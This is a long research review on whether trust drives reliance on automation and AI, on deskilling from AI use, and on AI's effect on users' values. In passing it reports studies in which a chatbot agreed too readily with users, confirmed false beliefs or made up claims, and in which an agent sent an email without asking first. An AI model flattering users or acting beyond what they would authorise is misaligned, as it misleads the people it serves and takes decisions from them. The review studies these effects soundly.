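Patton cites several studies in which people relied more on automation that was always present as their tasks got harder. The usual explanation is that an overloaded person has to let the system do some of the work, whatever she thinks of it. But *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that difficulty may lead people either to cling to a poor aid, as if to a "concrete life preserver", or to rely on it less because they see it make more errors. Patton also reviewed experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance, and found no consistent pattern.

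Whether people switch automation on seems to depend even less on how difficult the task is. In the truck experiment, students were less accurate and rated their workload higher in the harder version, but 60% and 55% of them turned on the alert in the two versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Their self-confidence did not change either, so they may not have noticed that they were doing worse. In a second experiment, 50 people tried to spot a hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others. They switched on an aid 52% of the time with five ships and 63% with twenty, and Patton found a significant difference only by comparing those two extremes. A third experiment suggested that perceived workload mattered, which fits the finding for the aviators, who rated their own workload.

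The order in which people learned a task also mattered. Students who had first dispatched trucks by hand were later more likely to turn on the alert than students who had started with it. The two groups did not differ in the gap between trust and self-confidence, so that gap cannot explain the effect. Patton suggests that students who had struggled without the alert could see more clearly how much it helped.

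Effort and defaults are intuitive explanations for reliance, but they have less direct evidence. Patton cites a review by Hoff and Bashir, who propose that the effort of engaging a system, the alternatives to it and time limits can change reliance without changing trust. She also describes research in which people who could choose between several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In another study, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, perhaps because switching took them less thought. This suggests that an initial setting could have a lasting influence on people who find it tiresome to change, though a setting people choose themselves is not quite the same as a default.

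### Losing control without trusting

The chatbot apparently convinced the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but the insurance clerk has read the claim, formed an opinion and found the software's recommendation wrong. Her judgement is still independent, but it doesn't affect what happens to the claim. She has lost control, one of the four parts of autonomy, and if she cares about treating customers fairly, she is also failing to act on her own values.

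The clerk may work harder than someone who trusts the system. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Patton argues that having to depend on a distrusted system can cause stress and extra monitoring, which takes attention away from other tasks. The clerk might read every water-damage claim with particular care and still accept the recommendation, because the justification would take ten minutes either way. She already thinks the software is bad, so persuading her of that would not help.

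Her case is hypothetical, and the experiments reproduce only parts of it. The aviators and the truck dispatchers were free to leave the automation off. None of these studies pressured people to accept output they had already judged wrong and then recorded how often they gave in. People can almost certainly lose control in this way, but how often this happens is not known.

### Why weak correlations may mislead

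A defender of trust could blame the questionnaires. Random error in measuring either trust or reliance makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is, and a standard formula corrects for this:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(consistency of the trust measure × consistency of the reliance measure)

If both measures had a consistency of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.25. Trust would then account for about 6% of the variation in reliance instead of 2%. For the true correlation to reach 0.5, the consistency of both measures would have to be as low as 0.3, and the main trust questionnaires are far more consistent than that. Correcting for random error alone therefore doesn't produce a strong correlation.

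Trust questionnaires can also be consistent and still measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared two trust scales and found that they measure separate constructs. An average over many studies may therefore mix a type of trust that affects reliance with one that does not, and the formula cannot correct for that.

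Measures of behaviour can also be crude. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a yes-or-no choice cannot distinguish moderate trust from complete trust. They prefer to record how far people move towards the advice. If someone estimates that a picture is 60% blue, hears 80% from a machine and settles on 66%, she has moved 6 of the 20 points, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If she had stayed at 60%, the weight would be 0.

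Trust and reliance must also both vary for a study to find a correlation between them. In the study by Fink and colleagues, 97% of people made the same choice, which left almost no differences for trust to predict. A correlation would also be hard to find if everyone in a study trusted the system about equally.

The timing of questions about trust may also hide a link between trust and reliance. The hand-position study suggests that drivers' memories of how much they had trusted the car may have faded before they reached the questionnaire. Ebinger and colleagues asked during the drive and saw trust and reliance change together. But Holland and colleagues asked every ten pictures and still found no change in trust, so better timing does not always show the two changing together.

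Some studies do find substantial links. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on trust followed an AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. They also used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation of −0.29 is close to the −0.31 between trust and monitoring in Patton's review, which again suggests that trust is really related to verification. The correlation with following recommendations may be high partly because the questionnaire asked about people's intentions as well as their beliefs, and intentions are closer to behaviour. Shaw and Nave also found a strong association between trust and following wrong answers, and Patton mentions several experiments in which trust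 statistically explained part of the effect of reliability on reliance.

Even a strong correlation between trust and reliance would not show which came first. According to Patton, Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation raises trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* offers some support, reporting that people who had become more dependent on generative AI trusted its health information more, and that their trust was less sensitive to whether the information was accurate. The researchers varied accuracy at random but not dependency, so people who already trusted the AI may equally have become dependent on it. If Sheridan was right, the clerk might come to trust the software simply because she has to use it every day.

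### An experiment that would settle it

To test this view, researchers would need to change trust while holding everything else constant, then see whether behaviour changes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes fairly close. It varied how warm an AI was and how far it tailored its answers to the user. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting after talking to the AI, so these features made little difference to reliance. People who considered the AI more competent relied on it somewhat more (a coefficient of 0.209), but the analysis found no evidence that warmth or tailoring affected reliance through trust. Warmth and tailoring may have been the wrong features to vary, since perceived competence was the part of trust associated with reliance.

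A more decisive experiment could give clerks identical software and identical claims, but tell a random half that the software had done well in earlier trials and the other half that it had done badly. The researchers would measure the clerks' trust before work began, to confirm that what they were told had changed it. They would also randomly vary the workload and the time it takes to overrule a recommendation. A log would record which claims the clerks delegated, which recommendations they verified and which they overruled. Clerks who heard that the software had done well might also guess that the experimenters wanted them to use it, and delegate more out of politeness. Comparing several ways of raising trust would help to rule that out.

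If the good story led clerks to delegate more and verify less, even when they were busy, trust would be a cause of reliance. If it raised their trust but didn't change their logged behavior, while an extra ten minutes of paperwork halved the number of recommendations they overruled, the view that circumstances matter more than trust would be better supported.

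## Whether reliance weakens the ability to act alone

The insurance clerk could at least tell that the software was wrong about water damage, because she had settled many claims by hand. A clerk who joined after the firm adopted the software might not notice the error. She could not correct a bad recommendation, and she could not do the job if the firm cancelled the software.

If people lose skills by relying on a system, those who began by trusting it may become unable to stop using it, and would find it hard to take back the judgement they gave up. Delegation would also be harder to defend as something people do on their own terms, since a carpenter who no longer understands tax can neither check her software nor do without it. On the view that circumstances explain reliance better than trust does, a lost skill is one of those circumstances, because it leaves a person with no alternative,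 whatever she thinks of the system.

### Practice and awareness

The classic argument that reliance on automation weakens people's ability to act alone comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied process control. Designers automate the routine work and leave people whatever they could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. But operators kept in practice by doing that routine work. They now do the job by hand only in rare and difficult moments, after months without practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training when their systems are automated.

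Suppose a skipper ferries tourists between islands and lets an autopilot follow the course on a satellite chart plotter. For three years she barely touches her paper chart or compass. One evening the plotter fails near a reef. She could find her position by taking compass bearings on two lighthouses, but she is badly out of practice. She also has little idea where the boat was when the plotter failed, because she had stopped following its progress.

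People who rely on automation can lose situation awareness as well as skill. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. People who only monitor a machine tend to lose it, partly because watching something that rarely goes wrong is tiring. Researchers call the resulting trouble the "out-of-the-loop" problem. A skipper who practised taking bearings last week can still be lost when her screen fails, but she will regain her awareness as soon as she works out where she is. Relearning a skill takes much longer. An accident while an operator is taking over from an automated system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the operator had lost any skill.

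### What workers and students report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks, for a total of 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, for instance by checking the AI's sources. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

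Workers reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that they did (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). For a worker with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point would go with a chance of about 43%. By contrast, each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%.

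General trust in generative AI, by contrast, was not detectably related to whether people thought critically (−0.01). Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task had already captured anything general trust would have explained. Their general questionnaire was also adapted from a measure of propensity to trust technology, which is a weak indicator of whether someone trusts a chatbot with a particular spreadsheet.

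Eighty-three participants mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically, but 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota reported not having "much room to ponder over the result". Skipping critical thought about the minutes of a meeting may be sensible. Lee and colleagues worry, as Bainbridge did, that people who never practise on such tasks will be unready for important ones. Their survey measured confidence in AI, which is close to trust, and self-reported critical thinking, which bears on independent judgement. It did not measure what participants could do without AI.

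In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied habits rather than single tasks. The 299 participants, all STEM students at five North American universities, reported their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of thought: reflection (noticing gaps in their own understanding), a need to understand why an answer is right, and critical thinking.

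The researchers fitted a model in which trust increases use and use weakens the habits. A student one standard deviation higher on trust scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on use. A student one standard deviation higher on use scored 0.66 lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Multiplying along the chain gives the indirect relationship between trust and critical thinking:

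0.64 × −0.41 = −0.26

In this model, trust mattered almost entirely because trusting students used AI more. The pattern was the same for students who were further along in their degrees or had more experience with AI. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper's estimate for trust and reflection (−0.39) falls outside its reported confidence interval (−0.54 to −0.45).

Choudhuri and colleagues raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits of thought and weaker habits lead to more use. But they surveyed each student only once, so their data fit another explanation equally well. Some students may never have cared much about understanding the material and welcomed a tool that would do the work for them. They would trust the AI, use it a lot and report little reflection, even if using it hadn't changed them at all. The causal directions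 in the model come from the researchers' theory, not from observing students over time.

Self-reports have another weakness, since someone who has stopped reflecting may be a poor judge of how often she reflects. Nobody in either survey had to do a task without AI.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied people much more like Bainbridge's operators. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI system in late 2021. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

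The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference.

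The decline may not be due to AI alone, because the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

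The examinations done with AI give a further reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the 28.4% they had found without it before it arrived, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Trials generally find that such systems raise detection, so one would expect the AI to have more than made up for a modest loss of skill. A lower rate both with and without it could mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The data are also compatible with the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suspect, which is that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in the unaided group had already got worse.

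The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), so any extra growths they missed were probably the less dangerous kind. At least one study, by Okumura and others, had a contrary result, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on it, treats it as a reassuring sign about the same type of AI.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, it seems unlikely that doctors with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of effort more than of skill, and a doctor who knew about it might be able to reverse it quickly. The study measured exposure to AI and unaided performance, so it provides direct evidence about the ability to act alone, but it did not measure trust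 or how much the doctors relied on the system when it was on.

### Trials that take the AI away

Random assignment deals with the busy clinics and the uninterested students. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through a series of problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. Then the sidebar vanished without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. These are the results for the last three problems:

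| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also applied to people who failed an attention check, removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was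 not.

In all three experiments, the difference in problems skipped was about half the difference in problems solved. So even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping could explain only about half of the effect. The rest must come from wrong answers, caused by less skill or less care.

How people used the AI seems to have affected how well they later worked alone. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first short test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who used it for answers may have cared less about a task that paid the same either way.

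Calling this deskilling would overstate the result. The comparison group had just done 11 problems by hand, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied answers missed that practice, but they may not have lost any skill they had when they arrived. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other trials that lasted longer or tested people later. In one by Bastani and others, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with the basic version did 48% better in practice than those without GPT-4, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. In another, Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage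 points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task, some with AI. The AI users did not finish significantly faster than the others, and they scored 17% lower on a test taken without AI. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

At least one trial found a benefit instead. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. As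 with the fractions, the students themselves chose how to use it. Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned access to AI, and different versions of it, but never how much of the thinking a person does. The explanation that skill depends on who does the thinking is therefore plausible but unproven.

The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as some of them took up generative AI. Those who did scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Most of the loss was among students whose homework had become both suspiciously quick and suspiciously good. According to the trade publication PPC Land, scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by about 7% on average, and by more after two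 years of use.

Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in scores among students who adopted AI with the change among other students over the same period. This controls for fixed differences between the two groups, but not for changes that coincided with adoption, such as a student losing interest in school and turning to AI for homework in the same month.

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who were still learning. Fan separates the skills people already have from those they are still developing, and the student results apply only to skills still being developed. They suggest that people who let a system do the work may never learn to do it alone, like the clerk who joined after the software arrived. The main evidence about people who already had the skill is still from the Polish endoscopists, and it is ambiguous.

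### Which lost skills matter

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with an AI assistant, that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to make value judgements that are truly their own, or to act on their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She is not disempowered, because she still knows where she is and can go where she likes.

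Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person rather than by what she is capable of, which challenges the view that the ability to act unaided is part of autonomy. On that definition, an ability is worth having only for what it lets her see, judge or do. This is persuasive for many skills. The skipper probably can't make rope either, but nobody would think her less autonomous for buying it.

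But the example assumes that GPS works. If the plotter goes blank near the reef, the skipper can manage without knowing how to use a sextant, because she can take bearings on two lighthouses. If she has also forgotten how to take a bearing, she cannot tell where the reef is, and she has lost the accurate view of the world that the argument was supposed to protect. Both skills seemed equally useless while the plotter worked. Whether she needs a skill therefore depends on the situations she might plausibly face, including a failure of the system.

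Sharma and colleagues could accept this and still say that she doesn't need the skill if she has a backup. A second plotter would help if the first one broke, but not if someone jammed the satellite signals. If that happened in mid-ocean, with no lighthouses in sight, she might need the sextant. How much practice is worthwhile depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and what else is on board.

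Withdrawal raises a different problem, because it can happen while the machine still works. Suppose the plotter's manufacturer doubles the subscription price. A skipper who can still work from a paper chart can cancel, but one who can't may have to pay, even though she always knows where she is and still sails where she wants. Her position weakened when she lost the skill, before the price went up, and a definition of autonomy based only on what happens to her would miss that. A competing plotter at the old price would protect her just as well as the skill would, and most people would prefer it to spending a winter practising chartwork.

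The ability to tell when the system is wrong is harder to replace. The skipper needs it even while the plotter is working, or she won't notice that it has put her on the wrong side of the reef. A second device helps only if she can judge which of the two to believe. If reliance on AI weakens people's habit of questioning answers, as the surveys of workers and students suggest it might, that loss is much more serious than forgetting how to navigate by the stars. However, those surveys are weaker evidence than the trials, most of which tested mathematics, coding or knowledge of a topic instead.

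### Use without trust

Lee and colleagues and Choudhuri and colleagues measured trust, or something close to it, and Budzyń and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested people without AI, but none of these studies did both. The evidence supports the claim that people who let AI do the work while they are learning often do worse alone afterwards, but it does not show that trusting the AI more makes the loss worse.

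Bainbridge's argument does not depend on trust. An operator who dislikes the automation but uses it because her employer insists gets as little practice as a colleague who admires it. Trust could still matter indirectly, because checking a system's work is also a form of practice. An insurance clerk who reads every claim closely before accepting the software's decision continues to exercise her judgement, even though she no longer decides anything. Patton and Wickens found that trust was more closely related to monitoring than to reliance, and workers in Lee and colleagues' survey reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. If trust works this way, then of two people who use a system equally often, the one who trusts it more should lose more skill.

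Testing whether reliance weakens the ability to act alone would take months or years. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to their results on tests taken without AI, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own attempt. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with the AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Researchers could add a measure of trust to either design with little extra effort.

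Researchers might measure endoscopists' trust in the AI and their unaided detection before any centre has it, then randomly choose which centres get it first. Every few months, all the doctors would look for adenomas in the same recorded examinations without AI, so that changes in the patients or the waiting list could not affect the result. A random half of the doctors using the AI would also receive regular reports of the growths it had missed, which should lower their trust. If those doctors maintained their unaided detection while using the AI as often as the others, trust would matter to skill beyond its effect on how often doctors use the AI.

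The researchers could also pay a bonus for accuracy in some of the tests. If the bonus brought detection back to its old level, that would mean the doctors had mostly stopped trying. If it made no difference, some of the doctors could work without the AI for a month, and how quickly their detection improved would show how much ability they had lost.

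## Whether people still act on their own values

Missing an adenoma is a mistake whatever the doctor values, so researchers can score doctors against an agreed answer. Many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer. Suppose a teacher is offered a better-paid job in another city, while her father, who is becoming frail, lives two streets away. She asks a chatbot what to do. It correctly calculates what she would have left after rent, describes the new school fairly and recommends the job, and she accepts it. The advice served her well if her career matters most to her, but if being near her father matters more, she made a choice that didn't reflect her own values, even though the information was accurate.

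A colleague in the teacher's position could take the same advice and do exactly what she wanted, so checking the advice for errors can't distinguish the two women. Shaw and Nave did not have this problem because their questions had the same correct answer for everyone, such as five cents for the price of the ball. A researcher studying the teacher has to find out what she cares about. If she later regrets the move, it may have gone against her values, and if she thinks it over and endorses it, it probably fitted them.

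### Beliefs, judgements and actions

The largest study of this question in real use is by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. They consider people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and they think people have to discover their values for themselves.

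The chatbot might wrongly convince the teacher that her brother moved abroad to avoid looking after their father. She could then act on her own values but apply them to a situation that doesn't exist. The chatbot might also tell her that adult children owe their parents nothing, and she might come to agree, although this conflicts with everything else she believes about families. Or she might know how she feels, ask the chatbot to write to her father about the move, and send him something much colder than she meant.

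A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what she did after closing the chat, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her own health. The doctor could override what she wants, but may well not. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user expressing regret or describing something she had done because of a false belief.

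One study took a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used language models to rate the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind | What counts as severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs of an actual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
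| Value judgements not one's own | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions at odds with one's values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The researchers looked for actual cases in every conversation with at least moderate potential, so the last column can include conversations that the column before it does not. The sample had about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for false beliefs, 720 in which a user seems to have adopted a false belief, and 270 in which a user seems to have acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

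The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. Nothing may have gone wrong in many of the conversations counted in the 8%, because a user who regularly asks the AI what to do about significant decisions can reach the moderate level even if she would be happy with every answer on reflection.

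People seem less inclined to hand over their vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. Elections or voting came up in 0.51%, so about one in 50 of those conversations included such a request. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. This suggests that people rarely delegate the decision, which is fairly reassuring for independent judgement, but a slanted answer about a candidate's position could also change someone's vote.

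### What users asked for

In most of the conversations with potential for false beliefs, the AI agreed too readily with what users already thought, or made precise claims about things nobody could know, rather than inventing things. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Where value judgements were at stake, the AI often judged people's characters, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users had nearly always asked it to. Where actions were at stake, it typically wrote complete messages, most often for personal relationships. Some users asked for wording, timing and emojis at every step of a romance and accepted what they got almost unchanged.

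In the actual cases, some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending accusing messages. Most of these users were still convinced when the conversation ended. Others sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, and soon regretted it. Some of them wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

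Users often asked for these answers, so they were delegating decisions more than losing them to the AI. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself disempowering, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. It becomes disempowering when it distorts the person's beliefs, judgements or actions. The defenders of well-placed trust could accept this standard, by which the carpenter who leaves her receipts to tax software is not disempowered.

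### How far to rely on the counts

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the 1.5 million conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those that seemed irrelevant, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated and summarized these, and the researchers grouped the summaries by theme.

One person rated 50 conversations as a check on the stronger model. Each conversation got seven ratings, three for the kinds of disempowerment and four for related conditions such as emotional attachment. The model and the person agreed exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and were within one level of each other on 96%. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a four-level scale a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level unless the person's rating was "severe". A one-level error, from mild to moderate, is also enough to add a conversation to the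 8%.

Rare events are especially hard to count this way. If the stronger model wrongly gave a severe rating for false beliefs to one in 200 of the conversations that got through the first step, it would make about 550 mistakes, nearly half of the 1,140 severe cases. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that uncommon. The first model also missed cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those in which the full ratings found moderate or severe potential.

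The researchers had only a handful of examples of actual cases to check against, and none for value judgements. They think their figures for actual cases are probably too low, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never go back to tell it. That seems likely, but it assumes that the model rarely mistook an ordinary complaint for regret. Finding no actual cases of distorted value judgement is very weak evidence that there were none, since people who have adopted someone else's opinion usually think it is their own.

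The ratings also do not compare users' choices with their values, which the model could only infer from what they typed. For value judgements and actions, "potential" mainly measures how much the user delegated. The study covers one company's product, mostly one version of it (Claude Sonnet 4.5), and looks at each conversation separately. If the teacher asked about the job in one conversation and said in a later one that she felt sick about having taken it, the researchers could not have connected the two. The results are therefore good evidence about reliance on a chatbot in personal matters, but weaker evidence about autonomy.

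### Authority projection

Sharma and colleagues did not measure trust. The nearest thing in their study is "authority projection", which means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. In mild cases, users tell the AI that it is the expert on some subject. In moderate cases, they regularly say that it knows better than they do, and in severe cases they submit to it completely. Most of these users treated the AI as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

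Conversations with more authority projection generally had more potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with more authority projection also had more signs of actual disempowerment. Of the four conditions studied in this way (authority projection, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI and personal vulnerability), authority projection and attachment had the strongest links to actual disempowerment. On the face of it, this supports the view that trust leads people to give up their own judgement.

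Part of the link between authority projection and distorted value judgement may come from how the two are defined. A user who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" shows both severe potential for distorted value judgement and an obvious sign of authority projection. One model gave both ratings after reading the same conversation. Trust scales that count the loss of critical judgement as part of trust have a similar flaw. The link with actual cases of distortion is less circular, but people who treat the AI as a master tend to come back for their next instruction and mention what they did with the last one. A more independent user might follow bad advice just as often without reporting it.

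Authority projection is also a questionable measure of trust. The teacher could trust the chatbot's figures completely without submitting to it, and some of the people who called it "Master" may have been playing a game. The model also flagged users who made the AI call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

The findings on dependence fit the view that circumstances matter more than trust. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no other sources of support, was estranged from them, or had rejected them. Some of these users may have relied on the chatbot because they had nobody else to ask, even though they didn't think highly of it.

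### Why users approved

Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise only because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

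One explanation is that people's approval in the moment is a poor guide to what serves them. The teacher has been agonising for a week, and when the chatbot firmly tells her to take the job, she gives it a thumbs up because she is relieved. She would have done the same whether or not the advice suited her. Developers who train models on such ratings could then be rewarding answers that people will later regret. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use in training. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones.

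The other explanation, which Sharma and colleagues also mention, is that people have a robust desire to defer. Someone may find it exhausting to decide everything herself and still be glad years later that she let the AI choose. If so, her thumbs up accurately reflects what she wants, and a chatbot that kept turning her question back to her would be following someone else's idea of autonomy.

In the actual cases, ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values and above average where they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are less informative, because the researchers identified many of those cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice would be expected to rate it badly. The high ratings show that users can approve of a conversation that has misled them. But they support the first explanation only for beliefs, because users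 don't want to be deluded, though they may want to hand over a decision.

The potential for disempowerment became more common over the year covered by the feedback, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that users came to trust AI more or that different people began leaving feedback, but they cannot tell from their data which of these explain the increase.

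### Regretting work that was good

People can also object to delegation even when the result is fine. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails by itself. In one task, it wrote and sent an email to a professor. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

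Trust averaged 3.10 for the email task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. The wish to be asked first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case they wanted to add or leave out something. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did more than the person would have authorised, even though it did the job well.

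The researchers inferred the students' regret from written comments and high success ratings, without asking about it directly. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the rest), so disappointment with the result may explain some of the drop in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account. The researchers chose the tasks, so the students had not freely decided to delegate them. The study measured trust and the wish for control, and did not check whether the email expressed something the student did not mean, so it is more relevant to control over what is done than to values.

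The students trusted the agent most when it compared three internship offers and recommended one. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the students being free to ignore a recommendation, as they were. The offers were also fictional. But choosing an internship depends far more on what a person wants from life than asking a professor for clarification does. If people are wary when an agent sends something but relaxed when it advises them, they may protect their control over what it does better than they protect their own values.

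### Regret and endorsement as tests

People can regret a choice even when it reflected their own values. If the teacher's new school closes after a term, she will probably wish she had stayed, even if the move was what she wanted when she made it. Many of the users who regretted sending AI-written messages had been rejected or blocked, or had made a quarrel worse. Some might have been delighted with the same words if the reply had been kind. "It wasn't me" is better evidence that a message didn't reflect the user's values than "I regretted it instantly", because it is about whose message it was rather than how things turned out.

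People also regret messages they wrote themselves and advice they took from friends. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of people who made similar decisions without AI, so it is unclear from their 0.018% figure whether the chatbot made regret more or less common.

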